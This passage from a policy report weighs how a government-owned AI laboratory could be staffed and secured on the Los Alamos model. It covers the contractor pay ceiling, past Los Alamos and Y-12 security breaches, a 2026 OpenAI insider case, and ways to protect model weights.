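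When the Department cancels an order, any of its requirements already written into a contract remain binding until the contract changes. Two laboratories can therefore work under different pay rules for years. Some contracts change quickly. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory in Illinois that does no weapons work, added the new order to its contract on August 18, less than two weeks after Danly signed it. However, adding an order does not remove an older pay clause elsewhere in the contract. The weapons laboratories could also end up with different rules, because NNSA's head may set separate policies unless the Secretary of Energy objects.

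The contract for a new AI laboratory would have no old clauses to remove. Its drafters should avoid copying the pay section of the Los Alamos contract, which contains practices that the Department is now abandoning.

### The pay freeze

The Department also controls the total sum for raises, a blunter tool than approving the design of pay. It used this control in December 2010. After President Obama proposed a two-year freeze on the pay of federal civilian employees, Energy Secretary Steven Chu announced a matching freeze for the contractors that ran the Department's sites, starting in January 2011. The freeze covered salaries and bonus pools at the laboratories.

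Consumer prices rose by about 5 percent over those two years, so a physicist whose salary stayed the same lost about that much in real terms. It is harder to tell whether the freeze drove people away, because the wider job market was weak. Federal officials can also loosen this kind of control, as NNSA did in 2022 by allowing raises while departures were high.

The government froze pay to show restraint during a budget crisis, not because of the laboratories' performance, and employees of a private company in New Mexico went without raises. This undercuts the contractor-operated model's promise to keep staff outside civil-service pay rules. A similar freeze at an AI laboratory could do more damage in two years than the first one did, because its staff could leave for a competitor at any time. The sponsor could promise in the contract to tie the annual budget for raises to an agreed survey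 of AI pay. Congress could still override that promise, but a Secretary would find it more awkward to break.

### How far apart the pay is

Los Alamos pays its employees an average of about $124,000. That average includes everyone from guards to division leaders, so an experienced AI scientist there presumably earns a good deal more. A laboratory director earns still more, but the operator has to pay any part of the director's salary above the ceiling.

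The Federation of American Scientists puts AI companies' pay at twice the federal pay cap for a new PhD and five times the cap for a senior researcher. If the Federation meant the cap on ordinary civil-service salaries, which was $195,200 in 2025, those amounts are about $390,000 and $976,000 a year. A government-owned laboratory could match the first in full and still be well below the ceiling, but it would fall at least $281,000 a year short of the second.

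The best-known developers pay more than that. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, across a staff of roughly 4,000. The invented developer gives that much to only 300 of its 4,000 people. Earlier in 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed his account, and as a competitor he had reason to exaggerate. A single bonus of that size would be nearly twice the most Triad can earn in a year for running Los Alamos.

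Employees often cannot sell shares in a private company when they like, and the price can fall. A cautious researcher might therefore accept $1 million in salary over $2 million that was mostly stock. This makes the effective pay gap smaller than the nominal one, but an offer of $695,000 would still be too low to compete.

### Three hundred people at $2 million

If all 300 moved to the laboratory, the operator kept paying them $2 million each, and officials accepted the full $695,000 the ceiling permits as reasonable, the government would reimburse $208.5 million of the $600 million total each year. The operator would be $391.5 million short every year.

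The shortfall is larger if the share pay is in stock options, because the government then reimburses only each person's $500,000 in cash pay and the operator must cover $450 million. By comparison, Triad's maximum fee in the year to October 2025 was $54.3 million.

| Pay for each of the 300 people | Most the government would reimburse | Left for the operator each year | Compared with Triad's maximum fee |
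|---|---|---|---|
| $695,000 in cash | $208.5 million | Nothing | None |
| $1 million in cash | $208.5 million | $91.5 million | 1.7 times |
| $2 million in cash, or in cash and plain share grants | $208.5 million | $391.5 million | 7.2 times |
| $2 million, of which $1.5 million is in stock options | $150 million | $450 million | 8.3 times |

If the operator gave up its entire fee, it could cover the pay above $695,000 for 41 of the 300 people at $2 million each. Spread over all 300, the fee would raise their pay from $695,000 to about $876,000. The citizenship requirement for clearances would reduce the shortfall somewhat by excluding some of the 300. If 100 could not get a clearance, the shortfall for the other 200 would be $261 million, still nearly five times the fee.

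The laboratory could raise the researcher's cash salary from $500,000 to $695,000, an increase of 39 percent, and her total pay would still fall by 65 percent. The ceiling might hardly affect the other 1,200 people in posts that need clearances, provided that each earned less than $695,000. It would be a problem for a few hundred people, many of whom the laboratory would most need to keep.

### Ways to pay more

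The head of an agency may exempt scientists, engineers and other specialists from the ceiling when this is necessary for "continued access to needed skills and capabilities", an exception that seems to fit this case. For an NNSA laboratory, the Secretary of Energy would make that decision and would have to consider each person's duties and how much taxpayers would pay that person. The FAR sets no upper limit on pay under the exception.

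Exceptions must be "narrowly targeted". That could easily cover a dozen people who know how to run the largest training jobs, but not three hundred. A lawyer could also fairly ask how a laboratory that had never employed such people could have "continued" access to their skills. Even with an exception, the other tests would apply, so the pay would still have to be reasonable and could not depend on a share price. A later Secretary could also withdraw the exception. Any plan that relies on it should cite a case in which an agency used it for around 300 people.

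Congress could instead set a higher ceiling for a fixed number of posts at the AI laboratory. Closing the whole gap of $391.5 million would cost about 7 percent of what Los Alamos spends in a year, and a frontier laboratory's computers would cost much more than that. Politics would be a greater obstacle than money. The present ceiling already exceeds the President's salary of $400,000, and the last time Congress made a major change to the limit, it cut it in half. Members from New Mexico would also hear from weapons designers asking why their own secret work paid less. Their objection would have some merit, since the government would be paying AI researchers more mainly because they had better offers.

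The operator can pay the excess from its own funds without any official's permission. Triad's fee is far too small to cover it, so the money would have to come from a rich parent, in practice an AI developer or a cloud company. AT&T ran Sandia without a fee, but the shareholders of a parent that gave $391.5 million a year would expect something in return. A researcher who gets most of her income from the parent has good reason to keep its interests in mind when she advises the government on which chips to buy or tests a rival's model.

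The developer could lend researchers to the laboratory for, say, two years, so that no one would have to give up shares. The researchers would remain the developer's employees, and their stock would continue to vest. This is the least disruptive arrangement for the developer, but the ceiling would still apply because it covers subcontracts. The laboratory could reimburse no more than $695,000 of each researcher's yearly pay, and the developer would bear the rest while the researcher was not working on its products. The researchers would then return to the developer knowing the government's methods.

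A fixed price could avoid the pay ceiling more cleanly, because the government agrees to a total instead of reimbursing each salary. *Subpart 970.15* (2024), the part of the Department's supplement that covers operators' fees, allows a management and operating contract to include fixed-price work. The pay rules generally don't apply if competition sets the price, but they do if officials negotiate it by analyzing the supplier's costs. The laboratory could buy a particular model or set of tools this way from a developer that set its own salaries. It could not easily buy open-ended research, because neither side could describe in advance what the developer had to deliver, and the government would have little say over the people doing the work.

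The statute is the best of these options. It should cover perhaps 50 posts at first, all paid in cash, with the total published each year so that Congress can see what it is paying for. Paying 50 people $2 million each would cost the government $65 million a year above the ceiling. The Secretary could use the existing exception for the first dozen while Congress considered the bill. An operator should not make up the difference with shares in its parent company, even for a short time, because the people paid that way would be the hardest to move to a different arrangement.

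If Congress refused, the laboratory would have to recruit at $695,000. Some researchers have already made enough from their shares that more money matters less to them, and a few of them might still come for the work or out of a sense of duty. They would first need to sell their stock in AI companies or put it beyond their control, and selling might be impossible until those companies went public. The laboratory would probably get some excellent people, but it could not count on getting 300 or on choosing which ones.

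## Keeping secrets from leaving with insiders

A clearance is based on what investigators could learn about a person's past. Once a researcher is inside, the laboratory has to limit what she can open and carry out, and notice any unusual behavior. The weapons laboratories have been rewriting these rules since the 1940s, usually soon after a security failure.

### Rules for people who already have a clearance

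Need-to-know is the oldest of these rules, and for the most sensitive weapons data, a manager's approval is not enough to establish it. The Department of Energy sorts such data into numbered categories called Sigmas, and a designer with a Q clearance needs separate approval for some of them. An AI laboratory could similarly put the weights of an unreleased model and the method for training it in separate categories.

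Classified work runs on networks with no connection to the internet or to the laboratory's ordinary office computers. Moving even a harmless file from the classified side to the open side requires an approved procedure. Portable disks and drives are the weak point, because someone can carry one out in a pocket. During the 2000s the laboratories therefore barcoded each disk or drive holding the more sensitive weapons data, assigned it a named custodian, kept it in a safe or a supervised library, and regularly counted the whole collection.

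It is now less clear how much of this counting the Department itself requires. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), an order approved on August 5, canceled eight older security orders, including the one on information security. It is meant to replace uniform, detailed rules with measures that each site fits to its own risks. Government-wide regulations still apply to classified material, but each site puts the details in a security plan that a federal official must approve. The order's information-security section has no rule on counting removable media. Operators may still have to count them, because old requirements bind an operator until its contract changes, and NNSA can set its own policies.

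An approved plan has the force of a Department order, so an operator that breaks it can face a civil penalty. The order also distinguishes an infraction, in which someone broke a procedure but no secret was lost or exposed, from a violation, in which a secret was, or may have been, lost or exposed. This flexible approach would suit an AI laboratory better than the old rules, which were written for disks and paper. But the quality of the plan would depend on the federal official who approved it, and few officials know how a training cluster works.

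Each weapons laboratory also has counterintelligence staff, who try to detect and defeat foreign spying and sabotage. Under the intelligence order the Department of Energy (2026) approved on February 23, the senior counterintelligence officer at a laboratory is the operator's employee but also reports to the Department's intelligence office in Washington. The head of that office must agree to the officer being hired and kept on, so a laboratory director cannot quietly remove an officer whose warnings are inconvenient.

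The counterintelligence staff review many of the laboratory's foreign contacts, including visits and joint research. The Washington office conducts investigations with the FBI. It also controls security inside the rooms accredited for intelligence secrets, while the federal field office handles physical security outside them. Field office staff have no automatic right to see what happens in those rooms. If an AI laboratory did most of its work in such rooms, the officials supervising its contract could have trouble seeing that work.

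An insider threat is the danger that someone with authorized access will use it to do harm, whether deliberately or not. The head of the Department of Energy's intelligence office also runs its insider-threat program, which moved there from the health, safety and security office in September 2025. The Department has a central hub that combines information about possible threats and monitors what people do on its computers.

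The Department's insider threat program has had a slow start. GAO found in May 2023 that the Department had not assessed the staff, technology and money the program needed, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Offers Recommendations to Help DOE Advance Insider Threat Program Implementation*. GAO also wanted clearer responsibilities. Giving the program to the intelligence office may help clarify them, but it does not provide the staff the program needs.

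Private defense contractors that do classified work must also appoint an insider-threat official, train staff and monitor classified systems. An AI developer with cleared facilities would have to do the same.

### Klaus Fuchs

The most damaging breach at Los Alamos took place during the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, began passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941. He arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944 with the British team. The Americans relied on British vetting. British security officers had heard reports of his politics but decided he was worth the risk.

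General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each group of scientists to know only its own part of the work. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded him to let scientists inside the fence discuss the whole problem together. This probably sped up the bomb's development. It also gave Fuchs, a capable physicist who worked on the plutonium design, a broad understanding of the secrets he was passing on.

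Nobody at Los Alamos caught Fuchs. American codebreakers found traces of a source in wartime Soviet cables, and in 1949 investigators matched them to him, three years after he had left New Mexico. He confessed in January 1950. A British court sentenced him to 14 years, the maximum for passing secrets to a country that was an ally at the time, and he served nine.

His confession led investigators to his courier and then to David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos who had also passed secrets. Greenglass testified against his sister and brother-in-law, Ethel and Julius Rosenberg, and the United States executed them in 1953. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos who had helped the Soviets independently, never faced charges, largely because the government did not want to reveal the decoded cables in court.

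The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. Espionage is usually estimated to have saved it a year or two, although Soviet scientists would clearly have built a bomb anyway. Britain introduced more thorough background checks, and the affair helped delay its full nuclear cooperation with the United States until 1958. The allied AI partnership that Belfield proposes would face the same difficulty, because each member would have to trust the others' background checks.

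### Wen Ho Lee

In the mid-1990s, American intelligence officials suspected that China had obtained secrets about the W88, a compact warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Investigators focused on Los Alamos and on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen who worked on computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions. The laboratory dismissed him in March 1999, two days after the *New York Times* reported the suspected theft.

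Investigators never showed that Lee had given China anything about the W88. But when they searched his office and computer files, they found that he had moved a large collection of weapons codes and data from the classified network to an unclassified one, mostly in 1993 and 1994, and copied much of it to portable tapes. He said he had destroyed the tapes, and the FBI never found several of them.

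In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts, some of which carried a possible life sentence. He spent 278 days in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. The case weakened when an FBI agent admitted that he had given inaccurate testimony against Lee, and defense experts disputed how secret and how useful the files were. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defense information, prosecutors dropped the other 58, and he went free. Judge James Parker apologized to him from the bench for the way the government had held him.

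A Justice Department review later criticized investigators for settling on Lee when many other places had also held the warhead information. In 2006 Lee received $1.645 million in a privacy settlement, with $895,000 from the government and the rest from five news organizations.

Lee was convicted of deliberately mishandling secrets, but never charged with espionage. Both parts of the case matter to an AI laboratory. Lee copied some of the country's most valuable software, and the laboratory noticed about five years later, while looking for something else. The government also jailed him on a theory it could not support. Asian American academic groups responded by urging scientists not to apply to the weapons laboratories. A similar boycott would hurt far more in AI, where so many leading researchers are of Chinese or Indian origin.

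The affair led Congress to create NNSA. It also led to lie-detector tests for thousands of laboratory employees, which many of the scientists resented. The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gave them a good argument against the tests. It describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that includes ten spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail nearly 1,600 innocent people, while one that failed only a few dozen people would miss eight of the spies. The Department later narrowed its testing.

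Computer monitoring has the same weakness, because spies are rare and innocent people do strange things. A monitoring system as accurate as that first test would flag about 240 of the 1,500 people whose posts at the invented developer need a Q clearance, and at most one or two of those flagged would be spies. An alert should therefore lead to a discreet inquiry, and nobody should lose their job or liberty because of an alert alone.

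### Two hard drives behind a photocopier

On May 7, 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, staff went to a vault to secure two hard drives that belonged to a nuclear emergency team and found them missing. The drives held information on how to recognize and disable nuclear weapons. The laboratory then closed because of the fire, and its managers did not tell the Department of Energy that the drives were missing until June 1.

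The drives turned up on June 16 behind a photocopier, in an area that investigators had already searched. The FBI found no evidence of espionage and could not establish who had moved them. One plausible explanation is that somebody misplaced the drives, panicked and put them where others would find them, but no one has proved it. Prosecutors brought no charges.

Twenty-six people could enter the vault without an escort, and they did not have to sign for the drives. The government had relaxed document-by-document accounting for much of its Secret material during the 1990s, partly to save money. After the loss, the Department tightened controls on vaults and on portable drives that held large collections of weapons data. The drives really were missing and someone could have copied them, so it would be unfair to call the incident a false alarm. It probably began with carelessness, and fear made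 it worse.

The delay in reporting matters as much as the loss. Staff had just seen what happened to Lee, so they had good reason to search a little longer before telling anyone. An AI laboratory that wants to hear about a missing drive within an hour should promise lighter treatment to people who report their own mistakes immediately, and keep that promise even when the mistake is embarrassing.

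### The disks that never existed

In July 2004 an inventory at Los Alamos showed that two classified disks were missing. Within days, a laser injured a student's eye. Pete Nanos, the laboratory's director, stopped nearly all work on July 16 and told staff that he would not tolerate people who ignored the rules. The laboratory restarted work in stages, and the riskiest activities did not resume until early 2005.

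Investigators from the Department and the FBI eventually concluded that the disks had never existed. Barcodes had been prepared for two disks that were never made, and the codes were entered in the inventory anyway. The inventory system therefore correctly showed two listed items as missing.

According to a 2005 GAO report, the laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost about $120 million, while NNSA estimated as much as $370 million. They disagreed mainly over how much of the idle staff's time to count. Nanos dismissed several employees over the disks and the laser accident. NNSA cut the University of California's fee for the year by about $5 million, more than half of what it could have earned. The disks had never existed, but NNSA cut the fee because the inventory was so poor that nobody could tell. Nanos left in May 2005.

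The laboratory then destroyed many of its portable disks, moved others into supervised libraries, and began replacing classified computers with machines that had no removable drives. These changes were sensible because they left fewer disks to lose or miscount.

A stoppage would be at least as expensive at an AI laboratory. Seven months' pay for the hypothetical developer's 300 best-paid people alone would be $350 million, and a rival would keep training models throughout. The site security plan should let officials freeze a single network or project while they check whether an item reported missing was ever there.

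### Classified files in a drug raid

On October 17, 2006, police found evidence in a Los Alamos trailer that one of the residents was dealing methamphetamine. They also found classified documents from the laboratory, on paper and on USB drives. These belonged to another resident, Jessica Quintana, a 22-year-old who worked for a subcontractor that was scanning old weapons records. She said she had taken the material home to catch up on her work, and investigators found no sign that she had given it to anyone.

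Quintana pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and received two years' probation. The following July, the Department proposed civil penalties of $3 million against the University of California and $300,000 against LANS. The university had run the laboratory when most of the weaknesses arose, and LANS had taken over in June 2006, four months before the raid. The Energy Secretary had already dismissed the head of NNSA, Linton Brooks, citing this and other security failures.

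The Department's inspector general found that the laboratory had not disabled the ports on some classified computers, although it could have. Elsewhere it had not followed its own policies, and neither its managers nor federal officials had checked carefully enough. The laboratory had spent two years improving its count of official disks, but an inventory includes only the drives the laboratory knows about, so it could not show whether someone had used another one.

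Two people had lost secrets through bad luck or overwork within six years, and closing the computer ports was simpler than asking everyone to be more careful. LANS blocked the ports and moved more work onto computers without drives. The Department ordered LANS to fix a list of other weaknesses by the end of 2008 or face fines of up to $100,000 a day for each one that remained.

### Scientists who went to China

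In September 2022 Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company in Utah, published *The Los Alamos Club*. *The Los Alamos Club* identified at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and then returned to China between 1987 and 2021 to do research. Some went on to work on hypersonic missiles, submarines and other subjects of military interest. Fifteen had been permanent staff at Los Alamos, and at least one had held a Q clearance. Chinese talent programs, which offer money and posts to scientists abroad, had recruited many of them.

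The report is good evidence that China valued people with Los Alamos experience, but it does not show that any of the 162 passed on secrets. Most had been postdoctoral researchers or visitors in open science, and moving home was legal. On average, about five people moved each year, and the report does not compare this with the number who left other American laboratories or stayed in the United States. Strider relied on public records and sells services to organizations worried about this kind of recruitment. Some of the scientists might have done equally well in China without working at or visiting Los Alamos.

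A court convicted one Los Alamos scientist, Turab Lookman, of lying to a counterintelligence officer about his dealings with China's Thousand Talents program. Lookman, a materials scientist, admitted the lie in 2020 and received five years' probation and a $75,000 fine. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage. The Department had barred laboratory staff from such talent programs in 2019.

### How the breaches came to light

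| Case | Type | How it came to light | Cost or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, 1944 to 1946 | Proven espionage | Decoded Soviet cables | Perhaps one or two years of Soviet effort saved; 14-year sentence |
| Wen Ho Lee, 1993 to 1999 | Deliberate mishandling; no charge of espionage | Search during a different investigation | 278 days in jail; $1.645 million settlement paid to Lee |
| Two hard drives, 2000 | Probably carelessness; never explained | Staff preparing for a wildfire | No criminal charges |
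| Two disks, 2004 | False alarm | Inventory | About $120 million to $370 million; about $5 million of fee |
| Jessica Quintana, 2006 | Carelessness, in the sense of knowingly breaking a rule without meaning to spy | Police call about something else | Probation; $3.3 million in proposed penalties |

The only loss that the laboratory's own inventory uncovered turned out not to have happened. In the three cases where someone definitely took or copied secrets, the first warning came from outside the laboratory or by chance. This record is harsh but biased, because the public rarely hears about it when a locked port or a suspicious colleague stops an employee. The cases are also little evidence of how well today's monitoring works, since it did not exist in 1994.

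The false alarm led to the most expensive reaction. Shutting down a laboratory looks decisive, while a director who keeps it open after two disks are reported missing risks looking complacent. The first security scandal at a cleared AI laboratory will put the same pressure on its director, so the sponsor should decide beforehand what evidence would justify a shutdown.

### The arrest at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. He is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty.

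OpenAI found the device on September 30, called in the FBI and fired Alfozan. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reported that the company had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The conference room had no security camera when the device was installed. The complaint alleges that cameras elsewhere recorded him near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it.

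The case looked more like espionage in October than it did by late November. The attorney general immediately called it a serious threat to national security. Prosecutors cited a one-way ticket to Riyadh and Alfozan's contacts with a member of the Saudi royal family, and a judge kept him in jail, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. His lawyers replied that he had an interview for American citizenship on November 6.

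Prosecutors then acknowledged they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. On November 24 the judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At that hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer.

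The investigation continues, and prosecutors have objected to Alfozan's lawyers treating it as complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). His trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, though the defense plans to ask for more time. Lee's experience is a good reason not to classify the case before then as either espionage, like Fuchs's, or a false alarm.

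If the allegation is true, OpenAI's staff did well to find the recorder about two days after it was installed. But the recordings reportedly date from throughout September, so someone may have been listening for weeks. A weapons laboratory would have banned personal recording devices from such a room and searched it for microphones. It would also have refused Alfozan a Q clearance because he is a permanent resident, not a citizen. The citizenship rule would have excluded him whether or not he did anything wrong, along with the invented developer's 500 noncitizens.

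Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets, and a later indictment added seven counts of economic espionage, according to the Department of Justice. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all fourteen counts. The stolen files concerned the chips and software that Google uses to train AI, so the case shows that an insider can do serious damage without taking the model weights.

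Companies also lose secrets through disputes with their own staff. On the day of Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and the researchers published a letter about how they had been dismissed. In a private company that is an employment dispute, but in a cleared laboratory an employee who told the public about a secret model could be committing a crime, even if they sincerely believed the model was dangerous. Such a laboratory would need the protected channel for dissent that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, with access to someone outside the operator's management.

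### Protecting files that everyone uses

A weapons laboratory can lock a design in a safe for most of the year, but an AI laboratory uses its model weights all day. Researchers test and modify them, engineers move them between clusters, and thousands of chips load them at once. The AI laboratory therefore cannot protect the weights by locking them away, but it can let staff use a model without letting them copy it.

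Most of the 1,500 people in the invented developer's cleared posts need only to send the model questions and read its answers, which they can do through a controlled program that never shows them the weight files. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need more access, but they can work on machines inside the secure network that read the weights and cannot export them. Perhaps 30 people would have to manage the files directly. Any transfer out of the secure network should require two of them to agree, and the laboratory could supervise this group most closely. The August security order similarly limits enrollment in the Human Reliability Program to the minimum number of people.

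Software accounts need the same limits. Automated programs start training runs, make backup copies and move files at night. A background investigation cannot vet software, so the laboratory should give each program access only to the files its job requires.

The size of a model's files makes them slightly harder to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, about 2,500 times as much as the roughly 800 megabytes that Lee copied. If the secure network's only outward connection carried one megabit per second, sending the whole file would take about six months. Over a ten-gigabit connection, ordinary in a data center, it would take less than half an hour. A strict limit on outgoing traffic would therefore make theft over the network much slower. But a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the laboratory would still need the blocked ports, locked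 rooms and exit searches that Los Alamos learned to use.

The barcode system would adapt badly because copying weights, unlike stealing plutonium, leaves the original in place. The weapons laboratories' accounting for nuclear material offers a better starting point. The Department of Energy's August order requires each facility to track this material from its arrival or production until its disposal and to be able to produce an inventory on request. Each facility divides its site into areas with separate accounts and must also consider whether a thief could gather several small amounts of material into a dangerous one.

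An AI laboratory could keep a similar ledger for every saved version of a model and every fragment spread across its machines. The ledger should record where the files are and each time a person or program reads them. Software can compare the ledger with the machines every hour, which would quickly expose an entry for a copy that nobody had made. The laboratory would have to prevent administrators who can copy the weights from editing the ledger.

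Training methods are harder to protect because they are partly in people's heads. The laboratory could divide them so that few people knew the whole recipe, as Groves wanted to do with the bomb. That would slow research, perhaps badly, because a training run can fail because of the data, the code or the chips, and specialists in all three have to talk to one another to find the cause. Oppenheimer's arrangement is probably better for a core team, with need-to-know applied strictly to everyone outside it. The laboratory would then have to accept that a spy inside the team could learn almost everything.

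Even an honest member of that team can leave for another job. She will have signed an agreement not to disclose classified information, but she will remember which experiments failed, and her next employer will benefit because she won't repeat them. If the laboratory pays her $695,000 and a competitor offers $2 million, her departure is the most likely way for the laboratory's methods to get out.

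## Defending sites and networks against outsiders

A foreign intelligence service that cannot recruit an insider has to break in, either physically or through the network. The weapons laboratories defend against both, and they give the strongest protection to whatever would do the most harm if lost.

### Areas within areas

The Department of Energy protects its sites through nested areas, an approach it calls graded protection. The outermost land may have little more than a boundary and patrols. Locks and badge checks protect ordinary government property. Classified work takes place in limited areas, which people without the right clearance can enter only with an escort. Large amounts of weapons-usable plutonium or uranium belong in a protected area, which has fences, sensors, cameras and armed officers. The protected area contains a material access area, where guards also search people as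 they leave.

The layers detect intruders and delay them until armed officers arrive. A sensor on the fence raises an alarm, a guard checks a camera to see whether a deer or a person set it off, and barriers slow the intruder. Sites plan their defenses around a secret official description of the likely attackers, known as the design basis threat. They test these defenses in force-on-force exercises, in which a team playing the attackers tries to reach a target while the guards defend it with mock weapons.

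NNSA also separates its networks by how sensitive their information is. One network kept off the internet links to the military's secret network, and another carries Secret Restricted Data among the sites, according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities*, part of its fiscal 2027 budget request. More sensitive programs have their own networks. An operations center monitors for intrusions around the clock, and NNSA teams attack the agency's own systems to find weaknesses.

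### What the guards and networks cost

NNSA had $1,245 million for security at its sites in fiscal 2026 and requested $1,306 million for fiscal 2027. More than half of the 2026 money, $666 million, was for guards. NNSA has more than 2,200 of them, so each costs about $300,000 a year, including training, weapons and vehicles. Cameras, sensors, barriers and defenses against drones cost another $235 million.

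Computers have a separate budget, which came to $688 million in fiscal 2026, including $357 million for cybersecurity. NNSA asked to raise the total to $935 million but may not get that much. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reported that a House committee's bill would give NNSA as a whole 17 percent less than it had requested.

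| Site | Security, fiscal 2026 | Security, fiscal 2027 request | Computing and cybersecurity, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $156 million | $161 million | $41 million |
| Lawrence Livermore | $101 million | $103 million | $84 million |
| Sandia | $95 million | $98 million | $63 million |
| Pantex, Texas (assembles warheads) | $180 million | $180 million | $14 million |
| Kansas City (makes nonnuclear parts) | $40 million | $52 million | $28 million |

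These figures come from the Department of Energy's budget request. NNSA's headquarters holds more than half of the computing money, so the sites benefit from more of it than the last column shows.

Plutonium and uranium account for much of the difference. Pantex's security budget is twelve times its computing budget, while Livermore, which gave up its largest stocks of weapons-usable material in 2012, budgets similar amounts for both. An AI laboratory would have secrets but no plutonium, so its spending should be divided more like Livermore's.

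Outside customers also pay part of each laboratory's security costs. Including their share, security costs about $7,500 per employee at Sandia and $12,100 at Livermore. At those rates, protecting the hypothetical developer's 1,500 cleared posts would cost $11 million to $18 million a year, about what it would pay six to nine of its best-paid researchers. But a small site still needs a complete fence and guards on every shift, so Kansas City's $40 million may be a better guide.

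### Three peace activists at Y-12

The best-known failure of these defenses happened at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which processes and stores uranium for weapons. Y-12 is a production plant, not a laboratory, but the government owns it and a contractor runs it under the same kind of management and operating contract as the laboratories.

Before dawn on July 28, 2012, an 82-year-old nun, Megan Rice, and two other peace activists, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed, cut through three fences around Y-12's storage building for highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on the building, splashed it with blood and beat on the wall with a hammer. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

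The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) reports that alarms went off when activists broke in, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. One guard inside the building checked with a movable camera, which was against the rules, and missed the activists even though they were in the picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the activists hammering assumed it was maintenance workers, who often turned up at night without warning. The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle to take a call and did not notice the activists until they walked up to surrender. He then let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks.

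A fixed camera covering the activists' entry point had been out of service for about six months. The Department required work on critical repairs to begin within 24 hours. Pantex classed its cameras as critical, but Y-12 gave its cameras a lower rating, so repairs could wait. When staff tested a device, they checked only that it sent a signal. Another feature, which would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone, was also broken, and nobody knew for how long.

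Y-12 made up for broken equipment by sending guards to look whenever an alarm went off. A senior NNSA security official thought this practice, together with frequent false alarms, might have made the guards complacent. NNSA had also told the site to plan for a smaller security budget, and the guard company had stopped its nightly interior patrols.

B&W Y-12, the plant's operator, looked after the alarms and cameras, while WSI Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract with NNSA. Dividing security this way had already caused a problem by 2006, when the inspector general reported that 90 new concrete barriers had gun ports too small for the sights on the guards' weapons. The guard company could have corrected the measurements before construction but had not passed them on. In 2012 the contractors and federal officials received a daily list of faulty equipment, but neither group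 worked out how the faults together affected security.

Oak Ridge Today (2012) reported that NNSA put the guards under B&W Y-12's control and gave the company 30 days to explain why it should keep its contract. A month after the break-in, a federal inspector found a copy of the guards' next security test in a WSI patrol vehicle. The guards were due to take the test the next day, and officials had to rewrite it, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. Investigators learned that many WSI employees had received the test and its answers. They found no evidence of intent to cheat but doubted the testimony of those who denied any such intent, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012).

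WSI lost its contract that autumn. B&W Y-12 stayed until 2014, when Consolidated Nuclear Security, a joint venture led by Bechtel, replaced it after a competition that NNSA had begun before the break-in. In 2020 NNSA decided to end Consolidated's contract early, partly over cybersecurity, but years later the company was still running Y-12.

The activists who broke into Y-12 never got through the walls, so the break-in does not show that thieves could have taken uranium. But an armed group could have reached the same wall before any guard saw them. An AI laboratory should have one company in charge of both guards and sensors, and its contract should set a deadline for repairing each kind of equipment. Such deadlines would cost little, but Y-12 had no firm ones for its cameras.

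### The SharePoint intrusion

In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in the version of SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that customers run on their own computers. NNSA was one of hundreds of organizations affected. Microsoft said three Chinese groups had been using the flaws since as early as July 7 (Salem, 2025, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*).

In Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025), Department of Energy press secretary Ben Dietderich confirmed that the SharePoint attack reached the Department on July 18. Microsoft released patches the next day. ProPublica reported that Dietderich said the Department was "minimally impacted" and knew of no sensitive or classified information that the hackers had compromised.

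Officials did not publicly list the systems involved, but a later news report identified one of the sites as the Kansas City National Security Campus, according to ExecutiveBiz. Like Y-12, the campus is a production plant. Honeywell runs it, and it makes about 80 percent of the nonnuclear parts for nuclear weapons. The Department confirmed that the breach had affected "a very small number of systems" there and said it had restored them. Eberly's *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility* noted that the hackers reportedly reached only office systems, not the computers that control the factory's machines. Microsoft blamed Chinese groups for the wider campaign, but that does not establish who broke into Kansas City.

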